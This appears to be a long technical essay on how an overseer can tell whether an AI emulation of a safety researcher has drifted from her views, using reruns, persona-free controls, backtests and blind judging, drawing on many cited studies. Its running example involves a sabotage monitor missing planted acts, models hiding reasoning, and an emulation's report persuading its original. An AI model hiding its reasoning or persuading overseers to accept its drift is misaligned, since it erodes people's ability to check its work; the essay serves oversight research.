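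Most real cases will be less tidy than this example, partly because probabilities don't add. The 9 May result lowered the fresh instance's probability from 0.70 to 0.45, which multiplied its odds by 0.35 (from about 2.3 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1). Had the emulation started at 0.20, the same evidence would have lowered it to 0.08, a fall of 0.12 instead of 0.25. The error from adding them is small in the middle of the scale. A Bayesian who treated the result and the rest of the month as independent evidence would have ended at 0.34, close to the 0.35 that addition gives.

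Causes can also depend on each other. If the fresh instance had ended at 0.55 instead of 0.45, the result alone would account for 0.15 of the fall and the rest of the month alone for 0.10, leaving 0.10 that appears only when both are present. Perhaps a colleague's message on 4 May described how easily a model can hide its reasoning, which made the emulation take the later failure more seriously. Shah analyses the extreme case, in which an agent fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each step seems fully responsible if the other stays wrong, so the two effects add up to about twice the real one. If the other step is rerun, each seems to have hardly any effect.

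Shah's solution comes from game theory. The Shapley value credits each cause with its average contribution over every order in which the causes could come in. With two causes the calculation is short:

- the result: 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 if it comes first, 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 if it comes second, average 0.20
- the rest of the month: 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 if it comes first, 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 if it comes second, average 0.15

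These add up to the full 0.35. Shah checked the method on an artificial case with a known answer, where two steps jointly caused an effect of 0.91, and it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. But the Shapley value divides the joint effect evenly, which doesn't show whether Ines would have connected the colleague's message with the experiment. The overseer should examine the joint effect of 0.10 before dividing it.

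Kawada and Kellis found another departure from simple addition. A Bayesian adds new evidence to the whole of their earlier leaning, but on arithmetic questions the models kept only 20 to 65 percent of their earlier leaning between two answers, measured in log odds. If an emulation did this with every new result, evidence from early May would have lost most of its influence by June, and how strong each result looked would depend on when it arrived. Kawada and Kellis did find that successive pieces of evidence had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects and that order mattered, although their models were answering as themselves and not as a particular person.

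### Comparing with the model underneath

The unexplained 0.10 could be drift towards the view the model would hold without the persona. To check, the overseer gives the persona-free control the same month of work.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, offer a way to measure how far a persona drifts towards a model's default manner. They scripted the user's side of 100 conversations of 100 turns each and replayed it to three models, running each model with a sarcastic persona, a cold persona, and no assigned persona. At each turn they scored the replies on seven-point scales and took the distance between the persona's score and the default's. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona's distance shrank by about 2.5 points in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini but only 0.2 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cold persona moved towards the default in all three, by 0.7 to 1.2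 points. An overseer therefore can't assume that the pull towards the default is equally strong in different models.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how far their characters slid towards the default and how far they strayed from their intended personalities. Both distances are useful for Ines's emulation, because movement towards the control is harmless if Ines is moving that way too.

In the example, suppose the control starts at 0.40 and ends May at 0.30, and the emulation's distance from it shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05. This alone doesn't show a collapse into the default, because both have read the same damaging result, and strong evidence should bring different people closer together. The rerun without the result is a better comparison. If the control stays at 0.40 in the rerun while the emulation falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the distance has shrunk by a third with little reason for it.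 This suggests that the persona is wearing off, and a similar shift toward the control on the baseline's unrelated questions would support that.

The control has to do the same work as the emulated researcher, because the model's default character can shift during that work too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked an internal measure of how far a model had strayed from its usual assistant character. The measure stayed within the normal range during conversations about coding and writing, but moved a long way in conversations about therapy or the nature of AI. An emulated safety researcher might spend weeks working on questions about the nature of AI, so its answers shouldn't be compared with those of an idle copy of the model.

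Without such a control, even a careful record of changes may not show what caused them. In *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to compete for water in a simulated desert. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a second copy that it could rewrite when it reflected on its memories. Some did, and across nine runs they added 111 moral rules, including 27 promises not to deceive themselves. One agent that began by seeking power resolved not to hide that aim behind spiritual language. In a separate test, the researchers varied how easily reflection was triggered. When it was triggered more easily, more agents revised their profiles, and they did so earlier.

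The researchers say they can't yet tell why the profiles changed. Ruthless characters sometimes added rules that protected others, which could have come from the scarcity, from the model's training to be helpful and harmless, or from a prompt that showed the old and new profiles side by side and so hinted that a change was due. To separate these explanations, they need an otherwise identical run without personas, which they have not done. They also tested only one model and saw few revisions (eight in 75 agent histories in the second test). An overseer who lets an emulation edit its own description should run this control from the start and keep the original description where the emulation cannot change it.

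### How readily models change, and whether they should

Reruns are worthwhile only if unexplained change is common. The best-known evidence that it is comes from Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They recorded a model's answers, had it do something that filled its context with text, and asked the same questions again. In the part closest to research, the questions were 51 survey items on political topics such as gun control, and the model either read a long text with a political leaning or researched a topic on the web and wrote a report.

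After reading, GPT-5 switched sides on 13.5 percent of the questions and Grok 4 on 27.2 percent. After the models did their own research, the rate ranged from 1.7 percent for GPT-5 to 10.8 percent for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues think the rates differed because models collect short excerpts and summaries when they do research but get whole documents when they read. In some cases, the models' actions changed more than their stated opinions. After research, GPT-5 chose differently in 9.9 percent of the tasks that tested its views through its actions, nearly six times the rate at which it changed its stated answers.

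To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the same books. The models generally changed more when they read more of the two conservative texts, but with the two progressive texts a model usually shifted early or not at all. Geng and colleagues suspect that the models had more room to move in the conservative direction because their first answers leaned progressive.

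The study does not test whether any shift was justified. A reader who supports a policy after finishing a long book in favour of it may have been persuaded by a good argument, and survey questions about gun control have no correct answers to check against. The study also had no control with unrelated text of equal length, so length or noise could have caused part of the change. The models had no persona, so the results show how a model's own opinions change, but not whether an emulation would keep to the opinions of the person it emulates.

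One of their follow-up tests shows why an overseer should use removal and isolation together. When the researchers masked the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts mostly persisted, so they concluded that the shifts came mainly from the broader framing of the texts. But they also gave the models only those relevant sentences. On conservative material, Grok 4 shifted on 90 percent of the selected questions after the full text, 87 percent with the ten most relevant sentences masked, and 77 percent with those ten sentences alone. The sentences look irrelevant if they are only removed, even though the isolation test suggests they were nearly sufficient. Most likely, the books made the same case many times, and either the ten sentences or the rest of the text was enough to move the model.

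These models date from 2025 and are several generations behind the current ones. In a newer study, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) did examine whether changes of belief were justified. They took hypotheses in biology that published experiments had already tested, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. They hid the decisive experiment, showed the model up to 16 related results one at a time, and asked after each how probable the hypothesis was.

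Because the answer is known, they could check whether the size of an update was right. If a result makes a model double its odds on a hypothesis, the actual odds that such hypotheses are true should also about double. The models changed their beliefs more than the outcomes justified, and their answers depended on the order of the results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but their probabilities scored no better than saying 50 percent every time. These results are a reason to be cautious about the 0.25 in the example. Ines, like the psychologists in McDiarmid's study, probably updates less than the evidence warrants, and an emulation that falls back on the model's own habits may update more than it warrants.

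Two other benchmarks record why each change happened, although both track the beliefs of users and neither asks a model to emulate a person. In Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, a simulated user talks to a model over 10 to 50 sessions, and one of four things happens between sessions:

- stability, where the user's view stays the same
- evidence-driven revision, where new information changes it
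- contradiction, where the user takes a position that conflicts with an earlier one
- drift susceptibility, where there is no new information but the conversation gives the model an opportunity to nudge the user

Their Evidence Sensitivity Index compares the second kind of session with the fourth. It is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate of the user's belief moved by more than a threshold, minus the share of no-evidence sessions in which it did. A score of 1 means the estimate always moved that much with evidence and never without it. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and the smallest Llama model 0.19. Those models are even older than the ones Geng and colleagues used.

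An overseer could compute the same index for an emulation from its log. If the emulation's belief changed in 9 of 12 weeks that brought a relevant result and in 2 of 8 weeks that didn't, the index is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. This takes little compute, so it is a practical way to decide which emulations to rerun. But the index ignores the direction and size of a change, and it treats evidence as either present or absent, as Myakala and colleagues acknowledge. An emulation that raised its confidence after every failed experiment could score 1.

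*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) records causes in more detail. It contains generated six-month conversation histories for 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns each. Events in the users' lives change their preferences, and the generator stores the event behind every change. One user, a restaurant owner, likes to be comforted with stories until she decides to run for city council, after which she wants step-by-step plans. She mentions the campaign but never states the new preference. The model being tested has to pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

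The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 percent right, and most did no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the outdated option more than a third of the time, against a quarter expected by chance. The problem persisted with shorter histories, so models were failing to update preferences as well as to remember them.

Models thus seem to change their views too readily in one study and not readily enough in the other, but the tasks differ. Geng and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion after it had read something persuasive, while Li and colleagues asked how an event would change someone else's preferences, which is closer to an emulation's task. An emulation could fail in both ways at once, adopting views from whatever it reads while keeping Ines's April opinions on subjects where she would have changed her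 mind. Rerunning a changed answer will only reveal the first kind of failure.

### What a cause does not settle

Once the overseer has found what caused the emulation to change, they still don't know whether it would have changed Ines too. Some things could change the emulation but not her, and others could change her but not the emulation.

Evidence can cause a change in the emulation that Ines would not have made. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether a single argument would change someone's mind with what real people had reported, and every model agreed with the people only slightly. Suppose Ines would have decided that the 20 planted acts in the 9 May experiment were far subtler than anything a real model would attempt, and lowered her belief only to 0.62. The reruns would still show that 0.25 of the emulation's fall came from a relevant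 result that it read correctly, but most of that 0.25 would be drift, because the same result would have moved Ines much less.

A change of mind can be Ines's own without new evidence, since real scientists also change their minds out of loyalty, rivalry or boredom. If she tends to lose interest in a method after a month of arguing about it, a faithful emulation might lose 0.10 without any new result, but it would have to do so for her reasons. An emulation that loses the same 0.10 after a month of unrelated text matches her only by accident, and it would probably keep falling in June, when she might have recovered her enthusiasm.

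## Testing the emulation's updates against the original's

The overseer can judge in three ways whether Ines would have changed her view as much as her emulation did in May. They can show her the same evidence and see what she concludes. They can build an emulation from her record before an earlier change of mind and check whether it makes the same change. Or they can ask her, or people who know her work well, whether the emulation's change is in character. Asking is the easiest of these to get wrong, though it looks the simplest.

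### Showing both the same evidence

In a matched test, the original and the emulation start from the same belief, see the same evidence, and report their new beliefs without seeing each other's. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran one with members of the public in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They recruited 391 paid participants in the UK through Prolific. Each person rated a statement on each of three topics, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree): universal basic income, penalty shootouts as a way to decide football matches, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, they then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

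Six models then simulated every participant individually, which gave 1,173 changes of belief to compare. Each model received the participant's background details, scores on a short personality test, familiarity with the topic, and actual first rating, along with the same three comments, and had to supply the second rating.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of the error |
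|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, errors in opposite directions cancel. By that measure only Llama was clearly biased, and GPT-5 Mini was the best of the six. But GPT-5 Mini was off by an average of 0.82 of a step per person, the second-worst result. That might not matter for simulating a whole population, but for an emulation of one researcher, only the last column matters, because errors about other people can't cancel errors about Ines.

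Whether 0.64 is a good score depends on how much people changed their ratings. A baseline that repeats each person's first rating would have an average error equal to the average human change, and many people didn't change at all. An overseer who runs a matched test should always score this baseline alongside the emulation. Part of the 0.64 is also retest noise.

The models gave too many neutral ratings and, with a few exceptions, too few extreme ones. People often kept their first rating, but when they changed it, they changed it a lot. The models changed their ratings more often and by smaller amounts. An emulation that did the same would portray a scientist who holds out for a year and then gives in all at once as one who concedes a little every week.

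The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of comments that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If Ines ranks three results A, B, C and her emulation ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The six models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random ranking would give. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, but each model favoured much the same ones whoever it was playing. An emulation can therefore match Ines's final belief for reasons that aren't hers, and then respond to the next result very differently from her. It is worth asking both of them to rank the project's results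 by how much they mattered, as well as for their final beliefs.

Detailed personas didn't consistently help. When Pohl and colleagues removed the background details, the personality scores or both for three of the models, the match with people's ratings improved in some cases and worsened in others. Hardly any of these details predicted which people would change their ratings, but some models relied on them anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B changed their ratings differently when playing agreeable people, and ethnicity and education affected how far GPT-5.2 changed its ratings. If a prompt describes Ines as stubborn, the emulation may be much more stubborn than she is.

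Giving the models the person's real starting belief did help. When they had to estimate it from the persona, they produced too few strong opinions, and when they updated from those estimates, all six differed systematically from the people. Pohl and colleagues infer a risk they call "simulation drift". In a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from the beliefs that the previous round produced. Because those beliefs are slightly wrong and models update badly from wrong starting points, the simulation can move out of the conditions in which it was accurate. They tested only single updates, so they didn't observe this drift, but an emulated researcher in its third week is also updating from beliefs that its earlier updates produced.

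An overseer can separate the error in an emulation's new update from the error it carried over from earlier. Suppose that after 9 May Ines is at 0.62 and her emulation is at 0.45. A second result in June moves Ines to 0.52 and the emulation to 0.33. A copy of the emulation that the overseer first set to Ines's 0.62 moves to 0.50. Only 0.02 of the 0.19 gap in June comes from how the emulation handled the June result, and the other 0.17 is left over from May. Correcting the May belief would do more good here than changing how the emulation reads evidence.

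Pohl and colleagues also point out that the Reddit comments, and people's reactions to them, may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more human than they are. Testing with Ines's unpublished results avoids that problem.

### Minutes instead of months

Pohl's participants gave their second rating moments after the first, with no time to sleep on the question, argue with a colleague, or try the idea and watch it fail. A matched test of this kind measures a first reaction. McDiarmid's psychologists gave their two answers more than a year apart, but they too answered right after reading a summary of each replication. Pohl and colleagues also chose topics that people care about but don't build an identity on, unlike a scientist's main hypothesis.

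Ines can give a more considered judgment than her first reaction without living through the whole project. The overseer can show her the raw results, ask what she believes that day, and ask again a month later, after she has had time to find a flaw or get over her excitement. If her two answers differ much, the overseer should compare the emulation's June belief with the later one.

The test mainly takes up the original researcher's time. The emulation may have read hundreds of papers and run dozens of experiments in three months, so the overseer has to pick the results that seem to have mattered. Ten results at half an hour each take the original five hours. On the illustrative figures used for the baseline, noise alone makes the difference between her answer and the emulation's vary by 8.5 points for a single result. Averaged over ten results, that drops to 2.7, so at best the test can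 detect an average overreaction of six points or more, and it can't show that the emulation overreacted to any particular result.

Ten results also leave out what happened between them. Ines reads in an afternoon that the monitor missed 14 acts of sabotage, while her emulation watched it miss them one by one and spent the next week trying to fix it. People who do the work themselves may well end up more pessimistic, or more attached, than people who read about it, and a matched test can't show which.

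### Replaying a change the original already made

A backtest uses months that the original has already lived through. The overseer builds an emulation from the person's record up to some date, feeds it the later evidence in the order it arrived, and checks whether it changes its mind in the same direction, by about as much, and at about the same time as the original did. The original hardly has to do anything, but the archive work for one change of mind could easily take weeks.

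Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to understand what goes on inside models, is a good example because it published its reasons for changing priorities. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that a reader can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a concept people would recognise. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale these autoencoders up to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team announced that they were giving the basic science a lower priority.

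One practical test of the autoencoders was whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. The comparison was with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was nearly perfect, even on new datasets and on jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training) that weren't in its training data. A classifier using a single entry from an autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about twenty entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

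The team called this result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave further reasons:

- Other groups had negative results on other jobs. One of these was Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who found that simple methods matched the autoencoders at jobs such as spotting bad datasets.
- The successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings, which seemed odd if the method was a real breakthrough.
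- The autoencoders had known faults, such as dictionary entries that fail to respond to the concept they are supposed to represent.

They kept the autoencoders as a tool, mainly for debugging, and said they would return to working on them if an especially important and tractable project came up or if there was real progress on the faults.

An emulation of one of the team's members would have to pass several checkpoints, and it can fail at each in a different way.

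| What the emulation has seen | What the team's record supports | What would count against the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the early record | Autoencoders are the main line of work | Doubts before any bad news has arrived |
| The harmful-intent result as well | Disappointed, but carrying on | Giving up at this point |
| The other negative results and the faults as well | Lower priority for now; still a useful tool | No change, or dismissing autoencoders altogether |
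| A clever fix for one of the faults | Interest, and perhaps a small project | No interest, or a full return |

An emulation that abandoned the autoencoders as soon as it saw the harmful-intent result would reach the same conclusion as the team but still fail the test, because it needed much less evidence than the team did.

The team's account is an imperfect answer key because it lists reasons after the fact and doesn't record what each member believed each month. Publication dates are misleading too. Smith and colleagues describe Kantamneni's paper as parallel external work, but Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, were among its authors and must have known its results well before most readers did. If an emulation of Nanda received the paper on its publication date, it would seem to lag behind him even if it were faithful.

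The post also presents the views of a group. In a discussion of it that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, copied to the Alignment Forum, one author attributed his own change of view to failed attempts at practical jobs, the accumulating faults, and how contrived the successes were. He called the team's own experiment just one factor, though "a more emotionally salient one", and added that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight it deserved. Another participant, who had worked on the early experiments, had gone further and lowered his opinion of interpretability in general. A backtest has to compare the emulation with one of these people, and the published post doesn't give any one person's view.

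Marks drew a different lesson from the same evidence. He doubted that the harmful-intent test showed much about autoencoders in particular, since even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten the probe. When a simple method that doesn't use interpretability wins, he argued, the main lesson is that interpretability as a whole matters less than people thought. He granted that people who had hoped for a complete and exact account of what models compute had a big update to make, but he had less to revise because he had always treated autoencoders as a sort of fancy clustering.

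That disagreement makes the backtest more useful, because the overseer can run the same evidence through an emulation of Marks and through the persona-free control. If the team member's emulation, Marks's emulation and the control all give autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as an available tool, the first emulation's agreement with the team is weak evidence of fidelity, because the model reaches that conclusion regardless of persona. If the emulation of Marks comes to doubt interpretability as a whole and the emulation of the team member doesn't, the personas have some effect on the model's conclusions.

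By December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) had described a later and wider move, from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to doing work that researchers can check on concrete tasks. An emulation that has passed the table's checkpoints can be run forward to this change without the overseer correcting its beliefs along the way. This would test for the simulation drift that Pohl and colleagues could only infer.

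### Including the times when nothing changed

The natural choice for a backtest is a dramatic change of mind, but an emulation that changes its mind at every opportunity will pass that test. Suppose a researcher's record covers twelve months and she changed her mind in two of them. An emulation that changes its mind every month catches both changes, and its fault is visible only in the other ten months.

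Forecasters of AI progress are convenient test cases because they publish estimates regularly, often with numbers. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) records a shift towards expecting slower progress, and roughly halves the chance of fully automated AI research within three years. A later post on the same blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), records a shift the other way, from expecting progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 to expecting it to be a good deal faster.

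There are quiet periods between such moves. In *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), a group of forecasters reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, although their model and evidence had improved and they felt somewhat more confident. This is a demanding test because a plausible argument could have turned the new evidence into a large revision. A faithful emulation should keep the date almost the same and narrow its range a little. One that moved the date by three years would fail, even if its reasons were sensible.

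### Keeping the outcome out of the model

Most models' training data includes the outcome of a famous change of mind, so a model trained on the announcement by Smith and colleagues can reproduce their conclusion from memory. A possible fix is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works on forecasting questions.

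Nine models answered 477 questions. Some had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and others after the latest. Each answer's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have seen in training. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48 percent of that gap.

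The newer questions might just have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended later, scored 0.136. On questions that neither could have seen, the two models scored about the same.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't expose the leak. Models specially trained to reason leaked more than the others, even though 98.8 percent of their reasoning made no reference to later events, the highest share of any group. The prompts in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) ask for dated evidence by requiring the date on which each fact first became public. This controls which facts the model cites, but it therefore probably doesn't keep knowledge of later events from affecting its answers.

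*Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes a way to catch some of this. The tester gives the model the same statistics and the same instruction to ignore later knowledge, and changes only the date of the forecast. A model that uses only those statistics should make the same forecast each time. A simpler check for the autoencoder case is to give the emulation only the early record and ask how promising the method is. If its answer already includes doubts like those the team published in 2025, it is remembering later evidence.

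It is safest to test on a change that came after the model's training data ended. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) lists reported cutoffs of June 2024 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these, only gpt-oss-120b could be tested fairly on the autoencoders. The others need a more recent change, such as the forecasters' quiet period in mid-2026. Stronger models leave fewer usable changes. A model's release date is the only firm limit, because reported cutoffs are only a guideline, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns. When the prompt claimed a later cutoff, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting from November 2023, though it may have guessed.

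Search tools also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, because the search engine ranks old pages using later data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection: filtering search results by date, having a model screen them for later information, limiting the other tools to earlier data, and blocking the pages that would give the answer. For a backtest of one person, it is better to turn search off and supply a fixed library of what that person could have read. The library should include papers that turned out not to matter, because an overseer who selects only the important ones tells the emulation what to conclude.

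The choice of question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2025 who is given a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the forecaster knows that every question in the test has already been settled, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 only in 2026. Similarly, an emulation that works out it is in a backtest can infer that a team changed course, because nobody would bother to test it on a team that carried on as before. Mixing in questions on which the person never changed their mind removes this hint.

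Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a certain date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models for *DatedGPT*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards, and took about 2,000 hours to train on a graphics processor. The models whose results they highlight scored 23 to 24 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25, so none could stand in for a researcher.

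Larger models exist with much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. After seeing examples, it can write very simple computer programs, even though it was never trained on text about digital computers. This is still a long way from research. Some later text slipped through the filters, so the model also has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect enough old text to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model could be used for a crude emulation of a scientist from the 1920s, whose changes of mind historians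 have studied, but not of anyone alive.

Clymer's idea of withholding all information from after 2020 and seeing what a capable system rediscovers faces the same trade-off. One participant in the discussion of *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* argued that a model would have to know very little to be unable to distinguish original research from a test whose answer people already have, and that restricting its knowledge this much would probably badly impair it as a researcher.

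For Ines, the best material may be changes of mind she never published. The emails, lab notes and half-written draft from a project she abandoned last year, for example, show when and why she changed her mind, and no model has read them. The overseer has to remove anything written after the change and check that her later papers don't reveal the outcome. A few such cases would be better evidence of her update rule than one famous case that the model has already seen in training.

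### Asking the original, and people who know her

In June, the overseer could show Ines the emulation's report and ask whether she would have ended up at 0.35. She would have to guess, because she didn't spend those three months on the project and hasn't seen the monitor fail firsthand. People misjudge how they will respond to evidence, as McDiarmid's psychologists did with good news, so a "no" from her is weaker evidence of drift than it sounds.

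A "yes" from Ines may be even weaker evidence, because the report may have convinced her. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were persuading strangers, whereas an emulation of Ines has read everything she has written and argues in her vocabulary and from her assumptions. Nobody has measured how persuasive people find a copy of themselves, but it would be surprising if such a copy were less persuasive than average.

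Here is an example of the damage, again with illustrative numbers. From the evidence alone, Ines would have gone to 0.62, but after reading the report she says 0.45. An overseer who asks her only then finds a fidelity gap of 0.10 instead of 0.27. The gap shrank because Ines moved towards the emulation, which hasn't changed.

To keep the emulation's report from influencing the original researcher's first answer, the overseer gives her the raw results without the emulation's commentary. She writes down her belief, the limits she would be surprised to see exceeded, and which results mattered most. She then reads the report and answers again. The overseer compares her first answer with the emulation's. The difference between her two answers shows how far the report moved her.

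That movement may be legitimate, because the emulation may have noticed something that Ines would also have noticed given three months. To test this, the overseer can have a model write an equally well-argued second report from the same results, supporting a belief of 0.80. For each question, a coin flip decides whether Ines reads the emulation's report or the opposing one. If the opposing reports change her beliefs about as much as the emulation's do, she is responding to good writing, and her approval of the emulation's conclusion is little evidence that it is right. If she resists the opposing reports and accepts the emulation's, that is some evidence that it reasons as she would. The test needs a fair number of questions, since she can read only one of the two reports on each.

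In a blind test, the overseer can show colleagues several conclusions drawn from the same evidence and ask which is Ines's. These might be her own sealed answer, the emulation's, one from an emulation of someone else in the group, and one from the persona-free control. All of them should first go through the same neutral rewriting, or colleagues will recognise her writing style rather than her judgement.

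Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, did something similar with Daniel Dennett. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on his writings, asked him and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model for each. Judges had to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The researchers had expected experts on his work to succeed 80 percent of the time, but the 25 who took part got 51 percent. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

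GPT-3 is old by the standards of late 2026, so experts would presumably find the task harder with a current model, which would be a reason to trust such judges less. People who had spent years on a philosopher's work picked out his answer only half the time. So if a colleague finds a conclusion "just like Ines", the overseer can conclude only that it resembles her published manner, which the emulation learned from the same papers as the colleague did. The experts were also judging Dennett's settled opinions, not whether he would have changed his mind.

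Blind judging is most useful when the judges can identify the original's answer. Suppose a colleague faces ten questions with five candidate answers each and picks Ines's sealed answer five times. Someone guessing would do that well only about one time in thirty, so her conclusions differ from the others in a way that someone who knows her can recognize. The overseer should then look at which conclusions the colleague rejected and why. If the judges do no better than chance, the emulation may be faithful, or the judges may not know her well enough to tell, and more questions won't show which is true.

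These tests make Ines less useful as a baseline over time. Once she has read the emulation's report on a question, she can't answer that question independently again, and after a few months of reading its work her other answers will shift as well. The overseer should keep some questions, and preferably one or two colleagues, away from the emulation's reports until the end of the project.

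## Changes of method, research taste and writing style

Evidence indicates which way a belief should move. A failed experiment should lower Ines's confidence, even if it's unclear by how much. But if her emulation adopts a different statistical model in June, loses interest in one kind of experiment, or starts writing longer sentences, usually no result makes the old way wrong or the new way right. The overseer then has no calculated answer to compare the change with, and Ines probably made no forecast either.

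### Many methods are defensible

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. No two teams made the same major decisions, and their estimates ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one. The teams' design choices explained very little of this spread. In an earlier project, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of background variables, and their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to nearly three times the odds.

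An overseer who checks the emulation's old and new methods will therefore often find both sound. That doesn't show whether the change was drift or legitimate, because a persona can steer a model from one sound method to another. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the immigration question to AI agents that differed only in a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. The gap between the two groups' average results was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports.

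The gap was close to zero in the first round. It widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. An emulation whose persona is wearing off could change its methods just as gradually, and every report would still look competent. The overseer needs a log of the analyses the emulation tried and dropped, because the final report contains only the one it kept.

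### Testing a switch of method

Suppose that Ines's emulation judges by hand in April whether a model's answers are lies, scores the same 50 answers twice in May and contradicts itself on 15, and has a second model do the scoring by June. The overseer should first check the log for a failure that came before the switch and that the new method fixes. The May contradictions came before the switch, but they don't justify it if the second model contradicts itself just as often.

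Next, the overseer checks how Ines has switched methods in the past. Perhaps she gave up hand scoring on two earlier projects, each time after noticing that her scores were inconsistent, and still read a sample of the answers. That history supports the emulation's switch, but if the emulation has stopped reading answers altogether, it has copied only part of what she does.

The persona-free control shows whether the model would have switched without the persona. For both the emulation and the control, the overseer reruns the month of May, 20 times with the scoring failure and 20 times without it.

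| | Switched after the failure | Switched with the failure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Control | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The control favors automatic scoring with or without the failure, while the emulation adopts it for a reason that has persuaded Ines before. If the emulation had also switched 13 times without the failure, the switch would most likely reflect the model's own preference. If both had switched only after the failure, the change would be one that most competent researchers would make, so it would not be a sign of drift, but it would be little evidence of fidelity to Ines in particular.

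### Methods that spread by example

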